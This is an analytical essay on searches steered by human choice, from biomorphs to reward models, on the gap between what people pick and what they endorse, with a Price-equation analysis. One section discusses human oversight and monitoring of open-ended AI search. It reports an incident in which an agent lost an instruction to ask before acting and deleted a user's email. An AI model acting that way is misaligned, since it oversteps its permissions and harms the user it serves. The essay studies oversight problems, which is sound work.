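# Appeal and value in searches steered by human choice

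## How people steer a search by choosing

An interactive search is a computer search steered by human choices. A program displays a set of candidates, a person picks some of them, and the program uses the picks to generate the next set. A candidate can be an image, a tune, a design, a written answer or the behaviour of a simulated robot. In interactive evolution, the program copies the chosen candidates with random changes (mutation) or mixes parts of two of them (recombination). People have used this method to make pictures and sculptures since the 1980s. They now use a related method to train AI systems on human ratings and comparisons of the systems' output.

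After enough rounds, a search steered by human choice arrives at something people have chosen many times, but they may not endorse it. A person can pick a thing because it caught their eye, then regret the pick on a second look. Anyone who runs an interactive search or judges its results needs to know whether people endorse what they picked or were only drawn to it at first glance. We start with what a pick does inside the program.

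### From biomorphs to evolved images

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an early and much-copied program of this kind to explain natural selection to general readers. Its candidates were biomorphs, line drawings of branching figures. *Accumulating small change*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins, 1986), describes the drawing rule. The computer draws a vertical line, splits it into two branches, then splits each branch in two, and so on. Nine numbers, which Dawkins called genes, adjust the rule. Gene 9, for example, sets how many times the branches split. A mutation raises or lowers one gene by 1, so every figure has 18 neighbours one mutation away.

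In each round the parent sits in the middle of the screen with its mutated offspring around it. The user clicks on one of them, it glides to the centre, and the program draws a new ring of offspring from its genes. Dawkins, in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, remembered breeding shapes that came to look like insects and flowers. (He also remembered eight offspring to a screen, which an editorial note corrects to fourteen. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, has the user choosing among nine drawings.)

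The loop is powerful because each round starts from the previous pick. Dawkins showed how much this matters with a phrase from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Typing 28 characters at random has about one chance in 10^40 of producing it. A program that copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase and repeated the process produced it in 43, 64 and 41 generations on three runs. The program needed no person to choose because Dawkins could give it the phrase to compare each copy against. He had no such target for the biomorphs and did not want one, so the user judges them by eye.

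Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, applied the method to computer graphics. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims 1991) describes a program that grew three-dimensional plants from 21 genetic parameters, each between 0 and 1. To make a child, the program copied the parent's parameters and, at typical settings, gave each one a 20% chance of shifting up or down by a random amount of up to 0.4, so about four changed on average. Reaching an acceptable plant took between 5 and 20 generations.

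For images, Sims replaced the fixed list of parameters with a formula that computes a colour for every point from its coordinates X and Y. A mutation could slightly change a number in the formula, swap one function for another (the absolute value of X becomes the cosine of X), wrap the formula inside a new function, or replace a piece of it with something random. The program could also mate two formulas. In one version, it compared them piece by piece and, wherever they differed, copied one parent's piece or the other's with equal probability. The user looked at a grid of 20 or so pictures, chose one or two, and got a new grid. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 rounds. The program also discarded slow formulas before displaying them, so the search favoured speed even though the user had not selected for it.

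Sims put a person in the loop because it is difficult to measure automatically whether an image succeeds visually. An ordinary genetic algorithm computes a score, the "fitness", for each member of a population of perhaps 100 to 1,000. Sims replaced the score with the user's choice and cut the population to between 20 and 40, partly because the user has to look at all of it. People can often recognise what they want without being able to write it down as a formula, and interactive evolution only requires them to recognise it. Sims reported that users of the image system usually stopped trying to understand why a formula produced its picture. Bullock describes the arrangement as a division of the artist's job in which the computer makes random alterations and the artist only sifts the results.

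A person who steers a search by choosing gives it very little information. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes a museum installation of the same name, which had 16 screens in an arc and a sensor on the floor in front of each. Visitors stood in front of the images they found most pleasing, and the program replaced the other images with offspring of the chosen ones. Sims pointed out that five selections single out one of over a million possible paths (16^5 is 1,048,576). But each choice of one image from 16 provides only four bits, as much as the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and doesn't record the visitor's reason. If one visitor chooses an image for its colours and another chooses it for its symmetry, the program breeds from the image's whole formula in both cases, including the parts that neither visitor noticed.

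A user's reason for choosing can also change from round to round. Sims described two ways of using his image system: a user can keep a goal in mind and pick whatever comes closest, or follow whatever looks interesting. Ray (1997), in *Aesthetic Selection*, called the users' criteria "whimsical" and observed that they change in each generation as new arrays of choices appear. This may not be a flaw in making art, but it means that forty picks in a row don't all reflect the same preference.

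### Explicit selection, implicit selection and reward models

Clicking on a biomorph and standing on one of Sims's sensors are both explicit selection, because the person acts in order to choose. In implicit selection, the program treats what the person does anyway as a choice, such as looking at an image for a long time or continuing to use a tool. The same hardware can serve for both, since the difference is whether the person means to choose. If Sims's sensors had timed visitors who did not know that their position counted, standing on one would have been implicit selection.

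People give implicit signals without effort, so a search can gather far more of them, but they are harder to interpret. People may linger over a picture because they like it, because it puzzles or disgusts them, or because they are waiting for a friend. An implicit signal can still be better evidence of value than an explicit choice. For example, using a tool every day for a year is stronger evidence that it is valuable than clicking a thumbnail after two seconds is for the thumbnail.

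How much this matters depends on the selection pressure, which is how strongly being picked affects what the search produces next. The pressure was severe in Sims's image system, where only one or two pictures out of 20 or more became parents. If a search instead gave each candidate offspring in proportion to how long people looked at it, the runners-up would also reproduce, and a careless pick would do less damage.

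Both kinds of selection need people to be present, and people are slow. The usual solution is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons and then scores candidates in place of people. People see two candidates, A and B, and report which they prefer. The model assigns each candidate a number, r(A) and r(B), and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), turns the difference into a predicted probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The search can then score thousands of candidates unseen by people and keep the best-scoring ones. Where the candidates are the outputs of an AI system, this is one form of approval-based training, or training a system to produce what people rate highly or prefer in comparisons.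 Only differences count in the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this candidate over the others, not that the candidate is necessarily good. Sims suggested something similar in 1991, proposing to save users' choices over many evolutions and build a system that generalises from them to what makes an image visually successful. He called this a difficult challenge.

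### Appeal, value and endorsement

Suppose a town wants a footbridge and lets its residents evolve the design. Every evening a program posts 16 renderings, residents click on the ones they like, and the next evening's designs descend from the winners. After a month, every rendering has a very thin deck hanging from very thin cables.

A candidate's appeal is whatever makes people likely to pick it, which for the footbridge here is slenderness. A candidate's value is how good it is by the standard the search ought to serve. For a footbridge, that standard includes looks, but also whether the deck sways under a crowd, what the upkeep costs, and whether someone in a wheelchair can get up the ramp. A rendering may show the ramp, but it does not show the sway or the upkeep, so clicks can select for a steady deck or low upkeep costs only when these happen to go along with something visible.

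A person endorses a choice when she stands by it in considered judgement, meaning with the relevant information, enough time and a fair comparison. If the residents get the engineer's figures, a week to think, and a sturdier design drawn from the same angle in the same light, some will drop the thin bridge. Others may keep it and say that the upkeep is worth paying for. They endorse the bridge, so their clicks were a good guide. Philosophers disagree about what standing by a choice involves, but on any reasonable account we could not have distinguished the two groups by their clicks alone.

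Endorsement does not guarantee value, either. If the engineer's figures are wrong, the whole town can endorse a bridge that sways. The sturdy design may have been better but died out on the second evening because it looked dull, before anyone had considered its merits.

The gap between appeal and value is narrower for abstract pictures, because their value lies mostly in how they look. Even so, a person can choose a picture from a grid of twenty because it is the brightest, then find it tiresome on a wall.

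### Human choice as a safety measure

A tiresome picture does little harm, but the stakes are higher when the candidates are agents that act in the world. Some researchers hope to find such agents by open-ended search, which should keep producing new and meaningful things without a fixed goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask how anyone could control such a search. They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm actually rewards. Agents that can learn also have incentives of their own. Biological evolution shows how these can differ. It rewarded survival and reproduction and produced humans who feel hunger and sexual desire, but humans now use birth control.

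One hope is that people could guide the search. They could select the products themselves, change the incentives during a run, stop an agent before it causes harm, or continue breeding the products afterwards. When people select, the explicit incentive is to be picked. This brings the search closer to the ideal objective only to the extent that people pick what is valuable, and the example of the town with the footbridge shows how they might not.

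Ecoffet and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that points both ways. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and foxes became tame within 30 generations of breeding for tameness, so the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". They also cite a 2014 computer experiment by Woolley and Stanley that combined interactive evolution with novelty search, a method that rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. Human input made that search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues left it to others to investigate whether human input can also make the products safer.

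They also conceded that relying on people can make a search require an impractical amount of human effort. They suggested testing whether models of human preferences, like those Christiano and colleagues used in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in 2017, could also guide open-ended evolution. A reward model would make selection faster and reduce the human effort involved, but it would not by itself make the choices match what is valuable. A model trained on the residents' clicks would still choose thin bridges.

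Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue more firmly for keeping people in the loop, on the grounds that only humans can define safety and desirable values. Their conference paper, *Position*, argues that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. An overseer could watch new products as they appear, intervene when one is unsafe, filter which ones feed into later rounds, and guide the process in interesting directions. They cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing among them, as an example of people and AI working together. Yet they grant that human capacity is limited, that people might misjudge complex products, and that a system could even produce useless things without anyone recognising them as useless. They suggest several research directions to address this, including a lightweight monitor that checks everything and refers doubtful cases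 to more resource-intensive supervisors, and a "complexity budget" that limits products to what people can still understand.

A person can also intervene too late. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which an agent built on OpenClaw, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, lost an earlier instruction to ask before acting and began deleting the user's email. The user could not halt it remotely. The incident bears quite directly on the hope that a person can step in, but only on that, because the agent was not running a search with a human selector.

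Their formal definition of open-endedness raises a further difficulty, which is that approving one screen of candidates does not mean later screens are acceptable. Let M_t be what an observer has learned from seeing everything a system produced up to time t. The system is open-ended if, for an observer who stops learning at t, there is always a later product that is harder to predict than the ones before it (novelty), and if an observer who keeps watching predicts later products better than one who stopped (learnability). The estimated risk of a product A is the harm h(A) that the observer should expect given M_t, or R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], and she accepts A if R_t(A) is no greater than some tolerance ε. A later product can exceed ε even though an earlier one passed.

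A reward model trained once and never updated is in much the same position as the observer who stopped learning. The analogy is not exact, because the novelty condition concerns predicting the products themselves, while a reward model predicts which products people will prefer. Its scores therefore don't necessarily go wrong. But an open-ended search will keep producing candidates unlike those in the training data, so somebody has to keep collecting new human choices, and the model saves only part of the work it was meant to save.

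New choices may not be an independent check. Sheth and colleagues warn that people who live with a system's products long enough may come to find them normal, so that human values shift towards the system rather than the reverse. Approval of a search's candidates could then rise from year to year even if the candidates had not improved.

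## Deciding what would count as endorsement

If people can come to approve of whatever a search keeps showing them, its operator should decide what would count as endorsement before collecting any picks. An operator who decides afterwards will be tempted to choose a standard the results already meet. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what a choice shows about the person who made it, and four are relevant to interactive search.

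### Choosing as evidence of preferring

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences". In the standard theory, each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more a person prefers that outcome. People choose the option with the highest expected utility. By this account, a resident who clicks on the thin footbridge prefers it to the other fifteen on the screen.

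Nobody chooses that consistently, so machine-learning researchers allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies Boltzmann rationality as their most common model. In this model, the probability of choosing candidate c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best candidate almost every time. If two candidates differ in utility by 1, the person picks the better one about 52% of the time when β is 0.1 and 95% when it is 3. The reward-model formula described earlier is this rule for two candidates with β fixed at 1.

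An interactive search can work with a weaker assumption, that the more interesting a person finds an item, the more likely they are to single it out. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), a study of which theorems mathematicians single out, calls this "monotone selection". Formally, Pr[y(x) = 1] = F(I(x)), where I(x) is how interesting the person finds item x, y(x) is 1 if they single it out and 0 otherwise, and F is any increasing function. Under this assumption, a person's picks show how they rank the items, apart from noise, but not how much more interesting they find one than another. Anyone who treats clicks as votes for the best candidate makes the same assumption, with "valuable" in place of "interesting".

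The best argument for revealed preference is that picks are decisions people actually made. Gangloff points out that surveys give small samples of answers to a question the researcher chose. He looked instead at Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, where contributors had listed some theorems as main results, curators had put some on lists, and the community had named some. For each group he fitted a set of weights on features such as proof length, and then tried one shared set for all three. The shared weights kept between 91% and 99% of each group's above-chance accuracy. A quirk of one group is unlikely to explain such close agreement between groups with different habits, though Gangloff warns that people with the same training may have learned to value the same things. This argument isn't available for most interactive searches, because people make every pick on the same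 screen.

The main objection is that things other than value also raise the chance that a result is picked. Mathematicians cite a well-known author's theorem more often than an equally interesting one by an obscure author. Teachers put a result on the curriculum because it is easy to prove in class. Many papers cite a dull lemma because their proofs need it, while a good result in a little-read paper goes unnoticed. Gangloff gives all these examples himself and adds that his data do not record anyone's reasons for picking a result.

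More data will not remove the problem. The parameter β describes random errors, which average out over many picks. But if brightness makes every bright candidate more likely to win, a million picks will give a precise estimate of value plus brightness, with no way to separate the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people depart from optimal choice systematically, for example when the framing of a question changes the answer. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out that people are choosing so as to frustrate their own preferences, even if we favour simpler explanations of behaviour.

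Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "prefer" can mean being disposed to choose one thing over another, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. A pick is direct evidence only of the disposition to choose, whereas endorsement is a judgement. If we use a theory that equates the two, we assume that people endorse what they pick, which is what we wanted to find out.

### Wanting a desire to win

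The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. In his terms, as set out in lecture notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. A second-order volition is stronger, since it is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. A game designer might similarly want to feel drawn to gaudy thumbnails without wanting that attraction to determine which game she makes.

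Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but does not want to act on his desire for it, so he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he should act on.

Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug, and their counterparts in an interactive search would all make the same picks. His account is most useful here because it makes sense of a person who says "I keep clicking on these and I wish I didn't", which is hard to express if preferring something just means clicking on it. (Researchers have since built models of users whose impulses conflict with their goals.) The willing addict also shows that people can endorse a desire they can't resist. Someone who can't pass over a picture of a cat may be happy about it. Much fast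 clicking may be like the wanton's drug-taking, in which case a test has no hidden endorsement to uncover, because the user will have a view only once she considers the matter.

The usual objection is that a second-order volition may have no better claim to be the person's own than the desire it judges. One question in the Pomona College notes is why we should stop at the second order. A man may wish that he preferred austere furniture, and also wish that he were less of a snob. Another is whether it matters how the two levels came to agree, since a person's upbringing could have lined them up. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on views like Frankfurt's, raises a related difficulty: someone whose two levels conflict could end the conflict by changing only the higher desire, as an unwilling addict would if he stopped minding his addiction. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt took up a similar question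 about the higher-order attitudes in later articles. This is a practical worry for interactive search because Sheth and colleagues warn that people's values may shift towards the system.

Frankfurt's test also doesn't account for mistakes about the facts. A resident may be content to be moved by beauty and click on the thin bridge without knowing that it sways.

### What a better-informed self would want

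Ideal-adviser accounts try to deal with ignorance. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds them up from the simple view that something is good for a person if she desires it. That view fails because she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we ask what she would desire if she had full information. She may also need to know the alternatives and be intelligent enough to understand the information. To choose between two films, she would need to know how each would affect her, which she can learn only by watching them. She must also reason properly from her ends to the means.

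By this point the hypothetical person may be very unlike the real one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to do mathematics has little to do with what is good for the labourer. To fix this, Peter Railton (1986) asked instead what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given their circumstances. Richard Brandt's earlier version required only the information available at the time. Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

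The best reason to accept them is that people correct their own choices in this way. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Sobel also answers a challenge from David Enoch, who pointed out that we clean a watch and change its battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If things are good only because we desire them, there is no correct answer for our desires to match, so why improve them? Sobel replied that information gives a person an accurate idea of what the option would be like, so that her desire is a response to the option itself. This reply is convincing for the footbridge. A resident who likes the rendering likes a bridge that doesn't sway, but the proposed bridge would sway.

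Full information is harder to defend. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Rosati made a similar case a year later. In Shemmer's summary of their shared objection, a fully informed adviser would have to know how each event feels to people living every sort of life open to her. To compare those experiences, she would need to occupy all the points of view at once, and some of them exclude each other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati, contrasts this comparison with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, where the eater keeps the same palate whichever she tries. A person deciding whether to live attentively towards others or stay deliberately insensitive is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could appreciate both lives might have no personality left with which to prefer one. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes,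 Sobel says that the limitations the theory removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

Another objection, from Rosati, is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her, since the adviser has feelings she lacks. Shemmer asks what would make the adviser give good advice. We cannot stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. He therefore requires that the actual person, or someone she reasonably trusts, could in principle see why the advice makes sense. Loeb (1995) goes further and concludes that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

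I think this matters less than one might fear to somebody evolving footbridges, because a resident can read an engineer's report without becoming a different person. Norlin doubts that Rosati proved the adviser impossible, and he observes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require knowing everything there is to know, not to those that require only what the person is capable of knowing.

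### What an overseer would approve of after long thought

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more modest standard, meant for steering an AI system rather than defining what is good for a person. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An ordinary interactive search instead acts on judgments people make in two seconds.

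This approach is attractive because the overseer can be an ordinary person. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* explains that to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". Suppose the system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could work out which box it is with enough reflection, but the overseer only has to know as much about the boxes as the system does. Christiano also expected mistakes to be mild. He thought an overseer who rated actions apathetically would get a half-hearted agent and notice the problem.

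The agent's decisions are limited by the overseer's judgement. Christiano conceded that at chess it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. If it considers enough possible actions, it will also find some that the overseer overrates. Longer reflection is not always safer, because thinking about something for a very long time could change what the overseer cares about. Christiano preferred that the overseer think for something like a few hours, at a desk under normal conditions.

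Interactive evolution adds a problem that his proposal did not have. A program that breeds renderings of bridges contains drawing rules and a record of clicks, but no information about sway. A resident could learn everything in the program and still know almost nothing about the bridge. The information needed for a considered judgement also has to come from outside the search.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that all these approaches look for the right preferences to satisfy. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options separately for qualities such as beauty, safety and cost, weighs these against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better,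 and may not find them equally good either. No utility function can represent options that can't be compared in this way, and a screen that requires a click hides the problem. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

The paper concedes that in narrow matters, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually weigh their values, so satisfying their preferences may be appropriate. It also offers a research agenda and claims no decisive argument. Agreeing on a standard doesn't settle the question of endorsement, because people can agree to a standard as hastily as they click on a picture. Still, the critique gives an operator good reason to let users answer "neither" and to establish which value a pick is supposed to serve.

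### What it takes to get from "picked" to "endorsed"

These accounts suggest two refinements to the standard of considered judgement for an interactive search. The relevant information is the obtainable facts that bear on the search's purpose, and the person must not disown what moved her to choose. The operator should write down in advance those facts and the time allowed for thinking, since more information or more time might always change somebody's mind.

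A bare pick comes with none of these assurances. Anyone who infers endorsement from it is relying on four premises:

- The chooser saw what matters. The screen, or something the chooser already knew, conveyed the properties on which the candidate's value depends.
- The chooser had relevant alternatives. Picking the best of sixteen thin bridges doesn't show a preference for thin bridges.
- The chooser was not acting on something they would disown, such as a wish to be finished or a weakness for whatever is brightest.
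- The chooser was judging the aspect at issue. If the operator wants to know which bridge to build and the residents are choosing the prettiest picture, both may be doing their jobs well and the inference still fails.

If a premise is false, the pick is no longer evidence of endorsement, but the person may still endorse the result. The residents who kept the thin bridge after reading the engineer's figures did endorse it. All four premises also have to be true of the same pick. If each were true of 90% of picks, and the failures were independent, all four would be true of only about 66%. In practice the failures probably cluster, because a user in a hurry is likely both to miss details and to pick the brightest option.

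Even when all four hold, a pick can mislead if the person had no preference but the program required a click. Asking people why they chose as they did wouldn't settle every case, because in some experiments people chose worse when they had to give reasons.

### A wallpaper pattern and a robot controller

When a woman evolves a wallpaper pattern for her own hall, the pattern is meant to be looked at, mostly by her. If she goes on liking it on the wall, no hidden fact about the pattern could show she was wrong. Sobel calls such cases matters of mere taste. We generally let people's desires settle them, and people can get the relevant information unusually easily, often just by trying the thing. Some philosophers deny that desires have this authority even here, though Sobel has argued that these philosophers offer no plausible alternative.

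Appeal can therefore be all the value there is, if she feels it under the right conditions. Sobel's example of a careful ice-cream test shows what these might be: the testers cleanse people's palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. For wallpaper, she should see the pattern in the light of the hall and at full size, because a thumbnail hides how it repeats. She should also see some patterns that did not descend from her earlier picks. If she chose a pattern because the program had marked it as popular, and she despises following the crowd, she should look again without the label. She should judge it as wallpaper, since a pattern that would make a striking poster may be tiring to walk past every day. In all these corrections, she looks at the pattern again and still judges it by her own taste.

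An awkward case is one in which she loves flamingos but wishes she had more refined taste. On Frankfurt's account, her love of flamingos seems to be the desire that isn't really her own. But the Pomona College notes raise the question of whether a person might sometimes be freer acting on the first-order desire, and this could well be an example if her wish comes from fear of what the neighbours will say. Under the standard above, she decides after thinking about where the wish came from. If she still can't decide, the accurate record is that she has no settled endorsement either way.

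Now suppose she evolves the controller of a warehouse robot, the program that turns its sensor readings into leg movements. She watches sixteen five-second clips of simulated robots walking on a flat floor and picks the one with the most graceful walk. A valuable robot would carry boxes without falling, even on wet floors, and without wearing out its motors. The clips show almost none of this. All sixteen controllers may also descend from one that slips on wet floors, leaving her no steadier robot to choose. She might readily agree that grace is a poor reason to buy a warehouse robot, and she may have chosen by grace only because the clips showed little else.

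To judge the controller, she needs results from trials with loads and spilled water, alongside the results for other controllers. Watching the same clip for longer won't help much because it doesn't show how the robot performs on wet floors, whereas she can learn nearly everything about the wallpaper's value by living with it for a month. If she sees the trial results and still keeps the graceful controller, accepting the extra falls, she has endorsed it. Her endorsement doesn't exempt the robot from any rule the warehouse has about how often a robot may fall.

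The difference lies in the purpose of the search, and the same robot could serve a different purpose. A theatre director might want it to cross a stage once a night, and she would value it mostly for its walk. She can judge the walk from a seat in the stalls almost as well as the woman can judge her wallpaper in the hall, but somebody should still test whether the robot stops before the edge of the stage.

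## Working out what selection on appeal does to value

Choosing a warehouse robot by how gracefully it walks can also affect how steady it is. If graceful controllers tend to stay upright on wet floors, choosing for grace will raise steadiness, even if the person choosing doesn't intend it. If the grace comes from long, light steps that slip, choosing for it will lower steadiness. An equation from evolutionary biology gives the size of this effect for any search in which the chosen candidates leave offspring.

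### The Price equation

George Price worked as a chemist, a science journalist and a computer developer before he took up evolutionary theory in London and derived the equation that carries his name. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let v be a candidate's value and w the number of offspring the program makes from it. Then

change in mean v = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(w Δv)/w̄

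where w̄ is the mean number of offspring and Δv is the difference between a candidate's value and the average value of its offspring.

The first term, the covariance Cov(w, v), is selection. It is positive if better candidates tend to get more offspring, negative if worse ones do, and zero if the number of offspring is unrelated to value. The second term is transmission, the average change in value from parent to offspring, with each parent counted once for every offspring it has. Appeal is not in the equation because it affects value only by affecting how many offspring each candidate gets.

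Suppose four bridges score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for steadiness, a mean of 5, and residents' clicks give them 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. If the program copies perfectly, the next four bridges score 4, 6, 8 and 8, and the mean rises to 6.5. The covariance gives the same increase, because the mean of w times v is 6.5 and subtracting the product of the two means (1 × 5) leaves 1.5. Now suppose mutation lowers every offspring's score by 2. The transmission term is −2, the total change is −0.5, and the mean falls to 4.5 even though the residents favoured the steadier bridges. Losses like this are to be expected once a design works fairly well, because a random change is then more likely to damage it than improve it.

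The proof takes two lines. The mean value of the next generation is E(w(v + Δv))/w̄, because each candidate contributes w offspring of value v + Δv. Subtracting the old mean v̄ gives the change in mean value, in which E(wv)/w̄ − v̄ equals Cov(w, v)/w̄ by the definition of covariance. Because the proof uses nothing else, critics have called the equation vacuous, comparing it to a footballer who says that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. The operator of an interactive search can also use it to identify what to measure. The program's log already contains w, but somebody has to measure v for both parents and offspring.

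Gardner also writes the covariance as the variance of v multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits w to v. When the variance is zero, value stalls no matter what people prefer. For example, if all sixteen bridges on the screen sway equally, no pattern of clicks can make the next set steadier.

The copying term can be larger than the selection term. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five old ones. Singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some of the surprising passages and filled the gaps with more obvious ones. The songs became simpler in spite of steady selection for complexity. Nettle then ran two other versions, one in which learners preferred simple songs and one in which they chose teachers at random and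 merely forgot. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical. An operator who sees value falling therefore can't tell from the trend whether to blame the picks or the mutations. (In DarwinTunes, where listeners' ratings bred short loops of music, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of music by public choice*, put a later standstill down mostly to less faithful copying.)

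Nettle raises another difficulty with w. Some political policies attract people on first hearing but lose support once people argue about them, so their "fitness" depends on whether we count everyone who adopted them or only those who kept them. Most interactive searches count the first click. If a program counted only the picks that the user confirmed the next day, w would be different, and the covariance might have the opposite sign.

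The simple form of the equation applies only when every offspring has exactly one parent. Gardner notes that the equation extends to sexual reproduction, so it can also be used for a program that mixes two candidates. If a program also adds new random candidates to each screen, the operator has to account for those separately.

### One pick from a screen of 15

The covariance can be worked out in advance if we are willing to assume how value and appeal vary among the candidates. Take a screen of 15, the size of Dawkins's biomorph screen if we count the parent. Each candidate has a value V and a surface attraction S, which is whatever draws the eye without making the candidate any better. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Appeal is

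A = V + 2S

so attraction counts twice as much as value. The user picks the candidate with the highest appeal, and it becomes the parent of the whole next screen. It has 15 offspring, the others have none, and the mean is 1. In that case the selection term is simply the pick's value minus the average value on the screen, so we only need to know how much V the winner can be expected to have.

We first work out how far the most appealing candidate is above the mean. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for the expected value at each rank in a normal sample. For the largest of n values, the expected value is the integral of n x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1), where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the result for n = 15 as 1.7359, so the most appealing of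 15 candidates is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean.

If V and S have correlation ρ, the variance of appeal, V + 2S, is 1 + 4 + 4ρ, so its standard deviation is √(5 + 4ρ).

Part of the winner's lead is due to V and part to S. For normal variables, a candidate whose appeal is k standard deviations above average has an expected V of k × Cov(V, A)/SD(A). The covariance of V with V + 2S is 1 + 2ρ, and that of S with V + 2S is 2 + ρ. Hence

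expected gain in V = 1.74 × (1 + 2ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

expected gain in S = 1.74 × (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

If V and S are independent, ρ is 0 and the denominator is 2.236. The pick is then above the average of the screen by 1.74/2.236, or about 0.78, in value and by twice that, about 1.55, in attraction. At ρ = −0.6, the denominator is √2.6, or 1.612, and 1 + 2ρ is −0.2. The pick's value relative to the average is then 1.74 × (−0.2)/1.612, or about 0.22 below it.

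| Correlation of V and S on the screen | Expected gain in value | Expected gain in attraction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.31 | +1.64 |
| 0 | +0.78 | +1.55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.50 |
| −0.6 | −0.22 | +1.51 |
| −0.8 | −0.78 | +1.55 |

The gain in attraction hardly changes from row to row, so a user who judges a search by how striking the winners look would have almost no idea which row describes her search.

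When the correlation between appeal and value is above −0.5, selection on appeal still raises value, but inefficiently. A user who could pick on value alone would gain 1.74 a round. If appeal and value are independent, she gains 45% of that, and can make up the difference by running the search for a little more than twice as many rounds. Below −0.5, each additional round lowers value.

The threshold of −0.5 comes from the weights. If appeal is aV + bS, its covariance with value is a + bρ, which changes sign at ρ = −a/b. If attraction has four times the weight of value, the threshold is −0.25. If the screen doesn't show value, as with the sway of the footbridge, a is zero and any negative correlation does harm. At equal weights, selection on appeal never lowers expected value in this model, however negative the correlation. An operator who can't change what people find attractive may still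 be able to display value more prominently, which raises a.

The effect of selection on value depends only on how appeal and value are correlated among the candidates on offer. Among all footbridges, slender ones might well be better engineered, since good engineers can use less steel. But if the sixteen renderings on offer descend from one design and differ mainly in the thickness of the deck, the slender ones sway more, and people who choose them for their looks also select for sway.

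Larger screens increase both gains and losses. With 200 candidates, the expected lead of the best is 2.75 standard deviations, so the gain of 0.78 becomes 1.23 and the loss of 0.22 becomes 0.34. Small losses also add up over rounds. Suppose mutation scatters the offspring around their parent with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both V and S, and doesn't lower either on average. Every figure in the table is then multiplied by 0.3. At ρ = −0.6, V falls by only about 0.065 in a round, which nobody would notice, but by 1.9 over thirty rounds. By then, the parent would be expected to have a lower V than about 97% of the candidates on the original screen.

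### How a search that helped can start to harm

That calculation held the correlation fixed, but in a real search it can change. A random first screen of footbridges is full of bad ones, so some mutations improve everything at once, as when straightening a crooked deck makes it prettier and safer. Residents pick these early, and each such change can be made only once. Eventually, most of the remaining changes that would make a bridge more attractive also make it worse in some other way. With appeal at V + 2S, a mutation that adds one unit of attraction raises appeal as long as it lowers value by less than two units, so residents will keep picking mutations that make bridges more attractive but less valuable.

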